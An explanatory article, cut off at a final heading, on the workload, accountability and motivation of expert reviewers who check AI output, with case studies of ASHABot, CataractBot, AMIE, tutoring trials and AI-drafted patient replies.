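# Expert reviewers in human-in-the-loop AI systems: workload, accountability and motivation

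## What do expert reviewers do, and what determines their workload?

An expert reviewer is a person with domain knowledge, such as a doctor, nurse, engineer or tutor, who checks, corrects or supplies answers for an artificial intelligence (AI) system, often on top of another job. Organisations use expert reviewers because AI systems make mistakes that only a specialist is likely to notice, and because the law reserves some decisions, such as a diagnosis, for licensed professionals. A design is human-in-the-loop if a person must act before anyone uses an AI output or before a question gets an answer. A referral is a question or output that the system sends to an expert. A reviewer's workload is roughly the number of referrals multiplied by the time each one takes, and both depend on the designers' choices.

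### A doctor, an engineer and a tutor

Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE provides a fairly pure example of a doctor checking AI output. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that interviews a patient by text but withholds any diagnosis or treatment advice. After the interview, it drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The physician remains accountable for the decision. The patients were actors working from 60 scripted cases, and in 93.3% of them the physician authorised the chatbot's message, with or without edits. Checking took about 60% as long as physicians in an earlier, comparable study had needed to conduct the whole text consultation themselves.

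Software engineers were reviewing each other's work long before AI. An engineer submits proposed changes in a "pull request", and a colleague reads it, comments, and accepts or rejects it. AI tools now write much of the code in these requests. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing (the survey went to people who had recently commented on code, so this is not a figure for all engineers). Part of that time now goes into working out what a change is for. One interviewee said that when he asks an author for a reason, the answer is "AI just did this and I left it like that." Of the respondents who compared their work with how it was before AI tools, 49% said that authors were more often unable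 to explain their own changes, and 26% said less often.

Coding agents, which are AI tools that carry out multi-step programming tasks, add another kind of referral when they stop midway to ask permission to run a command or read a file. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

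*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, describes a trial in five British secondary schools. An AI model drafted chat messages to pupils who had got a mathematics question wrong, and one of 17 human tutors approved, edited or rewrote each draft before the pupil saw it. The tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. They most often stepped in because the model kept asking probing questions after the pupil had lost patience.

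*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors at a German university. The tutors read logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and students of a statistics course, and each commented on at least five conversations a week. Because they worked from logs, the student had already received a bad explanation by the time a tutor spotted it.

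### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, make this difference precise. They complain that people use "human-in-the-loop" for almost any human involvement, and they propose sorting cases by the person's causal role. A person is *in* the loop, like a gate, if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. A person is *on* the loop, like a switch, if the process produces its output by default but the person can prevent, change or override it.

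Gates and switches can be hard to tell apart in practice. A human reviewer is a gate if the computer carries out its suggestion only after the reviewer approves, and a switch if it goes ahead unless the reviewer objects within a short time. The screen may look nearly the same in both cases. A compulsory sign-off counts as a gate however routine it has become, so the pupils' tutors in the British trial were gates, as were the physicians who authorised AMIE's messages. The German tutors were switches of the kind that Baum and Laux call asynchronous, who look at the record afterwards and whose corrections can only affect later behaviour. A reviewer who goes through a day's decisions in one batch is still a gate if the organisation holds them back until the review is done, because the reviewer can stop each one before it takes effect.

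For the study of workload, the distinction is useful mainly because it predicts what happens when a reviewer is too busy. At a gate, work stops until the reviewer answers, which may never happen, whereas at a switch the output stands unchecked and perhaps nobody notices. Neglect is easier to see at a gate but not necessarily more harmful, and a gate also tempts reviewers to clear the queue by approving everything. Baum and Laux argue that a person who clicks "approve" without exercising judgement provides no real oversight, whatever the organisation chart or a legal duty of oversight may require. They would sometimes prefer a well-prepared switch to a perfunctory gate.

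The same system can use a reviewer as both a switch and a gate, depending on where one draws the boundaries of the process. CataractBot, a chatbot for eye-surgery patients that Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) studied in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, sends its answer to the patient immediately, marked "unverified", and a doctor then confirms or corrects it. The doctor is a switch for the answer and a gate for the confirmation. If the bot replies "I don't know", the patient gets no answer until the doctor gives one, so the doctor is a gate for the answer too. The term "expert reviewer" here covers people in either position, since the same doctor may hold both within a minute.

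### Checking everything, or only what the AI cannot answer

Designers also choose how much to send to experts. In a verify-all design, an expert checks every AI answer, as in the British tutoring trial. In a refer-when-unsure design, the AI refers only the questions it cannot answer. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024), works this way. It forwards a question only when it finds no answer in its knowledge base, the approved documents and answers it draws on for its replies.

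Referring fewer answers reduces experts' workload, but in a refer-when-unsure design the expert never sees the answers that the system gave confidently and got wrong. The design depends on the system to detect the limits of its own material. A verify-all design avoids this dependence, provided the expert reads every answer.

Experts sometimes prefer to review only part of an AI system's output. In workshops that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) report in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants had better experiences when they reviewed selectively, concentrating on borderline cases or on areas where they had learned the AI was weak.

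Some arrangements fit neither description. The eight German tutors had a quota of at least 40 conversations a week between them, however much the students wrote. Under a quota, the reviewers' workload stays fixed, but the amount of unchecked material can grow.

### A formula for workload

A simple product brings these choices together:

expert minutes per day = questions per day × share referred × experts asked per question × minutes per reply

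A verify-all design refers every question to experts. Often only one expert handles each question, but some systems use more. ASHABot waits for at least three relevant replies before it forms an answer, because its designers did not want a medical answer to depend on one health worker with limited training.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives 200 questions a day. Its designers could have one expert verify every answer, which would take one minute per answer. Or they could refer only the 15% of questions that the chatbot cannot answer to three experts, each of whom would spend four minutes writing a reply to each question.

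| Invented design | Share referred | Experts per question | Minutes per reply | Expert minutes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify-all | 100% | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| Refer-when-unsure, three experts | 15% | 3 | 4 | 360 |
| Refer-when-unsure, one expert | 15% | 1 | 4 | 120 |

The design that refers 30 questions to experts takes nearly twice as much expert time as the design that sends them all 200. Writing an answer takes longer than approving a decent draft, and the questions the chatbot can't answer are likely to be harder. Each of the 30 questions also goes to three experts, who write 90 replies in total. If each question went to only one expert, the referral design would take less time. With three experts, a referred question takes 12 minutes of expert time, so the referral design takes less time only if the chatbot refers no more than 16 of the 200 questions, or 8%.

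The total does not show how much work each person does. If 15 experts share the 90 replies evenly, each writes six and spends 24 minutes a day, whereas a lone verifier spends three hours and twenty minutes. A designer might reasonably accept the higher total to reduce the load on each person, but it is uncertain whether 15 busy people will each find 24 minutes a day.

The verifier's "minutes per reply" combines reading time, which every answer requires, with rewriting time, which falls as the AI improves. Suppose the one-minute average consists of half a minute to read each answer, plus two more minutes to rewrite one answer in four. If the AI improves so that only one answer in twenty needs rewriting, rewriting falls by 80%, but the verifier still has to read all 200 answers, so the daily total falls only from 200 minutes to 120. In the three-expert referral design, an equal improvement,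 from 15% of questions referred to 3%, cuts the total from 360 minutes to 72. Better AI therefore saves much more expert time when experts see only the failures. These figures are also invented, but the asymmetry holds whenever reading takes appreciable time.

The volume of work can also change when AI is introduced. Users decide how many questions to ask a chatbot, while in software development the AI itself produces a large amount of material for review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of respondents said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become more difficult since AI-assisted authoring began, and 22% said it had become easier. The individual items also seem to have grown, as 60% reported encountering overly large changes more often and 13% less often. These figures reflect respondents' perceptions rather than measured times, but they suggest that two of the formula's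 terms have both changed in ways that increase workload.

### What reviewing costs the reviewer

The formula measures time, but work that takes a reviewer less time can still demand more attention and be more tiring. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers agreed that coding agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both.

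Besides spending time, reviewers expose themselves to blame, and a quick approval can carry as much responsibility as a long rewrite. The tutors in the British trial were ultimately responsible for every exchange, including the three-quarters of messages they left unchanged. The physicians who checked AMIE's notes were told to act as if they were accountable for what happened to the patient.

Reviewers can also spend effort on work that has little effect. One of the German tutors called the log reviews "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The tutors could not tell whether their comments changed anything, and the assistant's instructions changed in response only once in the three months. The tutors described the workload as manageable, but they lacked a reason to do the work.

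How heavily each of these burdens falls on reviewers depends on how they earn a living. Volunteers give up free time and lose no income by ignoring a referral, so their reward has to be something other than money, perhaps learning something or seeing that an answer helped. Risking blame is a particularly bad deal for volunteers because they aren't paid to take that risk.

Salaried reviewers lose no income by reviewing, but they have less time for the duties on which their employer judges them. The ANMs (auxiliary nurse-midwives) who answer ASHABot's referrals are government employees who already have a full job. At the software company, 28% of respondents said that reviewing affected their other responsibilities at least half the time. One engineer complained that leaders expect AI to speed everything up while code review is "not factored into anything". Another mentioned needing to merge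 three pull requests a week, a target that doesn't count reviews of other engineers' code. Salaried reviewers may also worry more about blame because they could lose their jobs.

Reviewers paid per item usually earn the same fee for a quick glance as for a careful check. At a hypothetical fee of 10 rupees per item, a reviewer would earn 600 rupees an hour from one-minute approvals but only 150 from four-minute answers. This gives reviewers a good reason to skip hard questions, and they have another if the client withholds the fee for rejected answers.

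## What happened when two health chatbots relied on experts?

ASHABot and CataractBot both run on the open-source software Build Your Own expert Bot and depend on Indian health workers who already have full working days. CataractBot's experts verified 92% of the answers it sent them, while ASHABot's experts produced an agreed reply to only 7% of the questions it referred. The gap partly reflects how willing the experts were to help, but a good part comes from how each system collected replies and what its designers counted as success.

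### ASHABot: one question, many supervisors

Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs) are community volunteers who get three or four weeks of initial training and are paid by the Indian government for each task. An ASHA with a medical question normally asks her auxiliary nurse midwife (ANM), who has 18 months of training and sees her about once a week. Microsoft Research and the Indian non-profit Khushi Baby built ASHABot so that ASHAs would not have to wait for an answer. ASHAs write or speak to it in Hindi on WhatsApp, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 composes the answers from material that doctors have selected.

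Ramjee and colleagues ran the bot for 107 days between May and August 2024 with 20 ASHAs and 15 ANMs in the Salumbar district of Rajasthan. (Their conference slides give 25 and 10, but the paper's per-person averages fit only 20 and 15.) Participants were not paid to take part, though Khushi Baby covered their mobile data as part of another project.

The team tried to keep referrals down before the bot went into the field. They started with the government's training modules for ASHAs, asked the bot 197 common questions, and added documents on the topics of the 76 it could not answer. In a test with staff, the bot still answered "I don't know" to 75 of 374 questions, mostly because of transcription and translation errors. For example, the software had translated "ASHA" into English as "hope".

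When the bot could not answer an ASHA in the field, it told her so and sent prompts to ANMs. An ANM received the question only after replying "Yes" to a prompt, and could then answer by text or voice. Once the bot had at least three relevant replies, GPT-4 combined the points that most of them shared into a single answer, using a majority vote if they conflicted. If there were too few replies, or a tie, the bot asked more ANMs. Doctors on the research team decided what to add to the knowledge base.

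The slides illustrate this with an ASHA's question about the side effects of Antara, an injectable contraceptive. Of the five replies, one is just "Hi good morning", another tells her not to worry, and the rest mention side effects such as irregular periods, weight gain and dizziness. The bot drops the greeting and merges the others into one paragraph, which reaches the ASHA about four hours after she asked.

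In the field it rarely went so smoothly:

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical questions and other clinical messages from ASHAs | 1,612 | |
| Answered "I don't know" and referred | 264 | 16.4% of clinical messages |
| Prompts sent to ANMs | 6,915 | about 26 per referred question |
| Prompts accepted | 1,491 | 21.6% of prompts |
| Messages from ANMs in response | 788 | about one for every two acceptances |
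| Consensus answers | 19 | 7.2% of referred questions |

ANMs turned down or ignored 78% of the prompts. They hadn't yet received the question, so its difficulty can't have been the reason, although their experience of earlier questions may have been. About half of the accepted questions then produced no message, and difficulty could well have mattered at that stage.

The 6,915 figure overstates how many separate requests the ANMs refused. Fifteen ANMs and 264 questions make only 3,960 possible pairs, so the bot must often have prompted the same ANM more than once about the same question. The average ANM accepted 99 prompts. If each was for a different question, she accepted 38% of the questions, which is still a minority but well above 21.6%.

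A few ANMs sent most of the messages. One sent 244 of the 788 and at least two others sent 100 or more, while three sent none. The ANMs sent 38% of their messages before their working day began at 9 a.m., with a peak in the lunch break and none after 5 p.m. They seem to have mostly fitted the bot around their jobs.

An individual reply took 31 hours on average, and a consensus answer took 59. A few very late replies probably raise both averages, since the standard deviation is about twice the average for individual replies and well above it for consensus answers. By the time a consensus answer arrived, the ASHA had usually found out elsewhere and often overlooked it. One ASHA, worried that she had given infants too much iron syrup, instead asked a community health officer, who reassured her.

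### How much did the rule of three matter?

Ramjee and colleagues report an average of 2.28 replies per question, with a standard deviation of 1.76. (Dividing 788 messages by 264 questions gives almost three, so their average evidently leaves some messages out.) These two numbers are enough to work out a minimum for the share of questions that drew at least one reply. For any count that cannot go below zero, the share above zero is at least the square of the average divided by the average of the squares:

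2.28² ÷ (2.28² + 1.76²) = 5.20 ÷ 8.30 ≈ 63%

If the average covers every referred question, ANMs replied to at least three in five of them. Some of those replies will have been useless, like the greeting in the slides or an "I don't know". Even so, much of the difference between 63% and 7% must come from the requirement for three relevant replies. Some questions probably had three replies and still failed because the replies were irrelevant or did not agree.

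A single ANM can be wrong. When one ASHA doubted the bot's correct advice on when to take iron tablets, her ANM agreed with her mistaken belief. But replies from three ANMs are not always independent. Two ANMs who were neighbours researched questions together and answered on each other's phones. This may well have improved the answers, but it weakens the case for counting votes.

The rule also held back the bot's improvement. Doctors were supposed to add the ANMs' answers to the knowledge base so that fewer questions would need referring later, but only 19 answers reached consensus in three and a half months.

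1,348 clinical messages got an automatic answer that no ANM checked. Before the launch, two doctors had rated samples of the bot's answers and judged 94% and 85% of them accurate. The research team and Khushi Baby staff also monitored the conversations, which might not be feasible in a larger deployment.

### What the supervisors said

After two months, Ramjee and colleagues interviewed ten of the 15 ANMs. They chose only ANMs who had answered at least two questions, because Khushi Baby had advised them to focus on active users. The interviews therefore left out the three who never sent a message, and their reasons may differ from those of colleagues who tried the bot and found it tiresome.

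Most of the interviewed ANMs saw no incentive, financial or otherwise, to answer questions, and the bot was one more online task for them. Some felt overwhelmed by the number of questions and thought many were too basic for experienced ASHAs to ask. One complained of "so many silly questions about pregnancy and vaccinations".

The ANMs also worried that a written record would reveal what they didn't know. "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer," one said, adding that people would judge her if the question turned out to be simple. The field worker had told the ANMs that ASHAs would receive their replies anonymously, but this evidently did not reassure them. Most ignored questions they could not answer rather than send "I don't know", so an unanswered question in the logs could mean that the ANM lacked either the knowledge or the time to reply.

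Many questions were hard to answer as written. An ASHA might ask about a dose without saying whether the patient was the mother or the newborn. Another asked how long a pregnant woman could safely walk. The ANM who received this question didn't answer it, because the answer depends on the pregnancy and a wrong one could do harm. She couldn't ask a follow-up question. The bot also made mistakes when transcribing spoken questions. It wrote the tuberculosis vaccine BCG as "BCC", and an ANM skipped the question because she thought it was about a vaccine she didn't know. ANMs could clear up such mistakes by playing the original recording, but they were reluctant to do so in public.

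The bot thanked ANMs for every reply, even when they wrote that they did not know the answer. ANMs wanted to know whether their answers were right. The researchers explained that the bot sent them questions because it had no correct answers, and the ANMs suggested that it could at least show them what their colleagues had written.

Despite the negative comments, most ANMs said they had learned something. The most active one treated the bot as a challenge and consulted a hospital doctor about eye donation to answer a question. Another researched the symptoms of ectopic pregnancy on YouTube and understood them, but never sent her answer because it was too long to summarise in the time she had. A minority felt that pooling the replies reduced their personal liability.

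Some ANMs sent many answers because they wrongly believed they would be evaluated on their activity. The researchers corrected this belief in the interviews, but some of the activity in the logs may have come from a fear of surveillance, and ANMs who understood the system might have answered less.

Ramjee and colleagues end with proposals they did not test. They mention that an earlier health chatbot project paid its experts and call for more work on whether this is sustainable. They also suggest comparing experts with their peers, which had worked with other frontline health workers, limiting how much each expert can contribute per day, and letting ASHAs rephrase unclear questions before the bot refers them. These three main proposals correspond to at least some of the complaints in the interviews, but a daily limit would have made no difference to the ANMs who sent nothing, and a public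 comparison could make the fear of judgement worse.

### CataractBot: a named doctor and a backup

CataractBot answers questions from people about to have cataract surgery at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore and the relatives or friends who accompany them. Sachdeva and colleagues analysed 24 weeks of its logs. The hospital signed up 550 people, of whom 318 sent at least one message. Seven experts checked the answers: four operating doctors, a senior doctor as backup, and two patient coordinators, who handle scheduling, insurance and other logistics.

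The bot first sends a medical answer to the doctor who will operate on that patient and asks whether it is accurate and complete. The doctor can tap "Yes", tap "No" or pass it to a coordinator. After a "No", the doctor types a correction, which can be short and ungrammatical because GPT-4 turns it into a proper reply. If the doctor hasn't responded after three hours, the bot also sends the answer to the backup doctor. After six hours it reminds both, and three times a day it sends them a list of everything overdue. Logistical answers go through the same process, with the two coordinators in place of the doctors.

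The percentages in the paper have several different bases, and it helps to turn them back into counts:

| What the experts did | Medical answers | Logistical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as accurate and complete | 1,065 | 282 |
| Marked wrong or incomplete, then corrected | 187 | 114 |
| Marked wrong or incomplete, never corrected | 8 | 10 |
| Gave no verdict | 8 | 123 |
| Total sent to experts | 1,268 | 529 |

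Users sent 1,992 messages, but 195 were small talk, so the experts received 1,797 answers. Sachdeva and colleagues report 1,648 of these (91.71%) as verified. The experts left the other 149 unresolved (the third and fourth rows of the table). They left 1.26% of medical answers and 25.14% of logistical answers unresolved.

The accuracy figures, on the other hand, count only answers that an expert judged. This hardly matters for medical answers, of which experts rated 84.52% accurate and complete. For logistical answers the paper gives 69.46%, but this ignores 123 answers without a verdict. Experts confirmed only 53% of all the logistical answers they received. (The paper also says that experts marked 75.96% of all answers "Yes". The counts give 74.96%, so this looks like a misprint.)

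Verification took 160 minutes on average, but 52% of medical questions and 69% of logistical ones went to the backup because the first expert missed the three-hour deadline. The average seems to combine some quick checks with a larger number that took more than three hours. The backup and the reminders were therefore used regularly, though we cannot tell from the logs how many answers would have remained unverified without them.

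### Did the experts' corrections make the bot better?

Experts marked 65.60% of the bot's answers accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.62% in the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the rise to the growing knowledge base. Each time an expert corrected an answer, a senior surgeon decided whether to add the new information to it. He approved about 71% of the answers he reviewed.

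This explanation is plausible, since most corrections added something the bot had lacked and its "I don't know" replies became less common. But those replies fell by only about eight points, so they can account for less than half of the rise. The rest could come from better answers, easier questions, or experts who had become quicker to tap "Yes". An independent doctor could have helped settle this by rating early and late answers without knowing which was which, but none did.

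Whether an answer gets a "Yes" also depends on which doctor reviews it. One doctor confirmed that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and another corrected the same advice to two weeks. Both versions entered the knowledge base, and the bot then answered "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days". Individual doctors kept correcting these answers to suit their own preference, so some of their work went into undoing each other's.

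The paper's claim that the experts' workload fell also calls for some caution, because only the share of answers that needed a written correction went down.

### Which questions did the experts leave unanswered?

The unresolved logistical questions were mostly about the surgery schedule. According to Sachdeva and colleagues, 78% of them came in a surge on the day before the operation. The bot had no access to patients' records and could only reply that it did not know, so anxious relatives asked again or tapped through its suggested questions looking for useful information. The coordinators then had to check each additional answer.

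Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that coordinators lacked an incentive, because a correction about one patient's appointment cannot go into the knowledge base and so doesn't reduce their future work. This may be right, but they had only logs and did not ask the coordinators. In some cases the reason may be simpler. Hospital staff were supposed to phone families the day before surgery to confirm the schedule, and a coordinator who was about to make that call had little reason to type the same information into WhatsApp.

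Doctors could also pass a question to a coordinator instead of answering or ignoring it, and they did this with 99 questions. The researchers examined 60 of the questions that experts had redirected and found that the bot had classified all of them correctly. Doctors were handing over simple medical questions, such as what counts as a light meal before surgery. A low rate of ignored medical questions therefore doesn't mean that doctors answered the rest themselves.

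### The experts' views from the pilot

The experts' own accounts come from an earlier eight-week pilot at the same hospital, with 49 patients and companions. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with the four doctors and two coordinators who took part. The experts were unpaid, in line with hospital norms. They verified 309 of 312 medical and logistical answers (99%), but the numbers were small and a researcher was on site to enrol patients, so this rate may be close to the best one can expect.

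The experts said they were fine with the extra task. One doctor said that a question took "only about 15-20 seconds" and was easier to deal with than his mailbox. He was the backup and also managed the knowledge base, and the ophthalmologist in that role was one of the paper's authors, so his estimate may not hold for a typical busy surgeon. Another doctor cited a commitment to patients and said the timing of questions was not a bother.

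The difficulties were mostly practical. Doctors rarely looked at their phones on the two or three days a week when they operated. One turned on mobile data only during breaks. Another had more than 5,000 unread WhatsApp messages and missed some from the bot. Five of the six experts used their personal accounts, so work messages reached them at home, and two were reluctant to answer after hours. The backup experts verified 37.5% of the answers, but they had often never met the patient and could offer only general advice.

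A written record also made these experts nervous. The doctor who managed the knowledge base said that they had to be "very lawyer-like" in case their words were later used against them. Unlike the ANMs, these experts kept answering. One doctor noticed that the bot improved with time and said, "I am mostly just saying yes." That could mean the bot's answers had become reliable, or that the doctor had stopped reading them carefully. The knowledge base manager once approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and the bot gave it to three people before anyone fixed it.

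### What separates the two cases?

| | ASHABot | CataractBot, 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| What experts receive | Questions the bot cannot answer | Every medical or logistical answer |
| Who receives it first | A group of ANMs | The patient's own doctor, or a coordinator |
| What the expert does | Accepts a prompt, then writes an answer | Taps "Yes" or "No", and writes only after "No" |
| If nobody responds | The bot prompts more ANMs | A named backup after three hours, then reminders |
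| Replies needed | Three | One |
| Experts' standing | Health workers with 18 months of training | Doctors and hospital coordinators |
| Result | 19 of 264 questions resolved | 1,648 of 1,797 answers resolved |

The last row compares different kinds of work. Most of CataractBot's 1,648 successes were experts tapping "Yes", which has no equivalent in ASHABot. CataractBot's "I don't know" replies are a better comparison because, as with ASHABot, the expert had to supply the missing answer. Of about 241 such replies, experts marked 145 "No" and, allowing for the few they never corrected, wrote a response to at least 127 (53%). The true figure is probably higher, since experts could also pass a question to a colleague who answered it.

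So on questions that needed a written reply, CataractBot's experts responded to at least half, and ASHABot's ANMs sent some reply to at least three in five. These figures make it hard to argue from 92% and 7% that doctors are diligent and ANMs are not. They don't show that the two groups were equally willing, because both are minimums and some of the ANMs' replies may have been worthless.

ASHABot referred only about 2.5 questions a day, but it sent each ANM more than four prompts a day. Experts checked every CataractBot answer, yet each operating doctor received only about two medical answers a day because each answer went first to one person. The backup doctor received about four. ANMs therefore received roughly twice as many requests as operating doctors, and their task was harder.

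Some of the differences in the table can't be sufficient on their own. Doctors and coordinators at the eye hospital used the same buttons and had the same backup and reminders, and still the coordinators left 25% of their questions unresolved. A named recipient and an easy task do not guarantee a response when the questions are repetitive and the answers help only one patient. Having to write does not always put experts off either: after tapping "No", they supplied a correction in 94% of cases, usually within a couple of minutes. (An expert who did not want to write could of course have avoided tapping "No" in the first place.)

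CataractBot had a named doctor, a quick check, a backup and experts with professional authority, and ASHABot had none of these. Any one of them could account for the difference in results, or they might only work in combination. The settings also differ. A surgeon is already responsible for the patient who is asking and will probably see that patient within days, whereas an ANM answers for a group and may never know which ASHA asked. To separate the causes, researchers would need to vary one feature at a time within the same deployment, for instance by sending a random half of ASHABot's referrals to a single named ANM with a backup.

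Neither the ANMs nor the experts in CataractBot's pilot were paid, so pay does not explain the difference between them. The hospital's experts had other reasons to answer, such as duty to their own patients. The ANMs had fewer such reasons, so payment might still have helped them.

### Later deployments

Both bots have since grown. Ho and Jain's *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop* describes CataractBot at three Sankara hospitals, in Bangalore, Hyderabad and Jaipur, with more than 3,000 patients and over 20 doctors who verify answers. The bot now also reuses answers a doctor has already approved. ASHABot has reached more than 11,000 ASHAs in five districts of Rajasthan and Maharashtra, who have asked over 50,000 questions. Its experts are still a pool of ANMs. Microsoft's *HealthBots* page lists two more bots with the same design, OncoBot for cancer patients and DRBot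 for people with diabetic eye disease.

These figures cover users and questions, but Ho and Jain, one of whom worked on both original studies, do not report how often the experts replied or how long they took. If ASHABot still referred 16.4% of questions, 50,000 questions would have produced about 8,200 referrals. Whether ANMs answered them matters much more now than it did with 20 ASHAs.

Awareness of ASHABot seems to be high among ASHAs in some places. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) reports interviews with 20 ASHAs in rural India, 19 of whom had heard of ASHA Saheli, ASHABot's name on WhatsApp. But ASHAs who have heard of the chatbot don't necessarily use it, and the interviews did not include the ANMs who would have to answer its referrals.

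## How much time and attention does reviewing AI output take?

One of CataractBot's doctors said checking an answer took 15 to 20 seconds. A reviewer's total workload also depends on how many answers arrive and how much mental effort each one takes. AI often reduces the time per item because the expert types less. But drafts that take almost no effort to produce tend to become more numerous, and the expert has to follow someone else's wording and decide whether to trust it, which can be harder than writing down what she already knows.

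### Patient messages: less typing, more reading

In 2023 some American hospitals began showing doctors an AI-drafted reply next to each patient's online message. The doctor can start from the draft or from a blank page.

Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, followed 122 physicians in San Diego. They randomly assigned 25 of the 52 volunteers to get the drafts immediately and the other 27 to get them three weeks later, while 70 colleagues served as controls. With the drafts, physicians spent 21.8% longer reading before replying, and their replies were 17.9% longer. Their writing time fell by 5.9%, which could easily be chance. Given starting medians of about 26 seconds of reading and 70 of writing, they spent nearly six seconds more on reading and about four seconds less on writing.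 One 103-word draft suggested that a patient's elbow might need an X-ray. The physician kept its first sentence and sent 59 words explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the five weeks before and after 162 Stanford clinicians got a similar tool and found no significant change in time spent. Yet the 73 clinicians who answered both surveys rated their task load at 61 out of 100 before and 47 after, and they also felt less exhausted by work.

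The drafts probably don't account for all of that relief. The average clinician used a draft for fewer than nine replies in the five weeks. Gastroenterology's physicians and advanced practice practitioners used about one each, yet those who answered the surveys reported a drop of 16 points, though these respondents may have used more drafts than their colleagues. The study had no control group, so a quieter summer month or optimism about the new tool could explain some of the change.

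Later results on time spent look similar at other hospitals. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, examined 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases, but more than half of those replies kept less than a tenth of its text. Clinicians made real use of a draft in only about a quarter of all replies. In New York, Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, analysed the logs of 75 health professionals, who started from the draft 19.4% of the time.

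| Hospital | Type of reply | Reading, seconds | Writing, seconds | Total, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | Before drafts | 26 | 70 | |
| San Diego | Weeks 4 to 6 with drafts | 31 | 65 | |
| Stanford | Before drafts | 113 | 147 | 260 |
| Stanford | With drafts | 118 | 150 | 268 |
| Dutch hospital | Blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Dutch hospital | Draft, 10% or more kept | 53 | 74 | 153 |
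| Dutch hospital | Draft, less than 10% kept | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| New York | Not started from draft | | | 355 |
| New York | Started from draft | | | 331 |

The San Diego rows cover only the group that got the drafts first. The Stanford figures are averages. The others are medians, so the Dutch reading and writing times don't add up to the totals. The hospitals also measured time differently, so comparisons only make sense within a hospital. At the Dutch hospital, clinicians who kept a good part of the draft wrote faster, but the extra reading time cancelled the gain. Clinicians were slowest when they started from the draft and then discarded most of it. This happened in 302 replies, compared with 227 in which they kept a good part.

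The New York figures come from NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, which reports a saving of 24 seconds per reply. The system drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that got no reply. The 19.4% usage rate must therefore refer to messages that staff answered, so they used roughly four of every hundred drafts. Those four save about a minute and a half in total, which staff lose again if they spend one second glancing at each of the other 96. The drafts may not account for all of the 24 seconds, since staff probably used them for the easier messages.

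*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. It reports that time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians still felt less burdened.

### The saving comes from drafts that doctors leave alone

In a controlled experiment reported in *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine ophthalmologists at the hospital group that uses CataractBot to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. Different doctors answered each question in three ways: from scratch, by editing an AI draft, and by telling the AI how to revise its draft. Writing an answer from scratch took 52 seconds on average, and editing an AI draft took 28.

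Doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts in the editing condition, however, and those took 50 seconds, about as long as writing from scratch. The remaining drafts must then have taken about 21 seconds each, roughly the time needed to read them. When correcting a draft takes as long as writing an answer, the saving follows a simple rule:

average saving = share of drafts left unchanged × (time to write − time to read)

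Here the time saved is 0.76 × (52 − 21), or about 24 seconds. The main way to save more is to leave more drafts unedited, but some of the doctors seem to have left too many. One saw a draft telling patients they could wash their hair after a week. He would have said two weeks, but he didn't change it because it was "not completely wrong".

Overall, other doctors, who didn't know how each answer was written, rated the AI-assisted answers as more accurate and more complete than the handwritten ones. They judged 14 of the handwritten answers harmful, compared with seven of the edited answers and five of those the AI had revised on instruction. The handwritten answers averaged 90 characters, about a quarter of the length of the others, so some of the time saved by AI was time the doctors would never have spent on a full answer.

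Doctors rated giving instructions as the least demanding method, even though an answer that needed instructions took 85 seconds, compared with 52 seconds for one written from scratch. When they wrote from scratch, they worried about leaving something out. A draft gave them a list of points, and checking a list evidently felt easier than recalling one.

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much editing doctors would do if they insisted on the reply they would have written themselves. They compared AI drafts with replies by expert clinicians, sentence by sentence, to calculate what share of the clinician's reply the draft already contained (recall) and what share of the draft the clinician would have kept (precision). For three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, recall was 26% and precision 7%. Combining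 the two in the usual way gives a score of 0.10, which they interpret as a 10% reduction in editing. Training the models on 144,000 past conversations raised the score to 0.14. The models were particularly bad at asking patients for more information.

The score counts sentences, not time, and a draft can be acceptable without matching what a given doctor would have written. It is probably best read as the editing load of a very exacting doctor. The ophthalmologists were near the other extreme, accepting three-quarters of their drafts unchanged.

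### Code review: the number of items doubles

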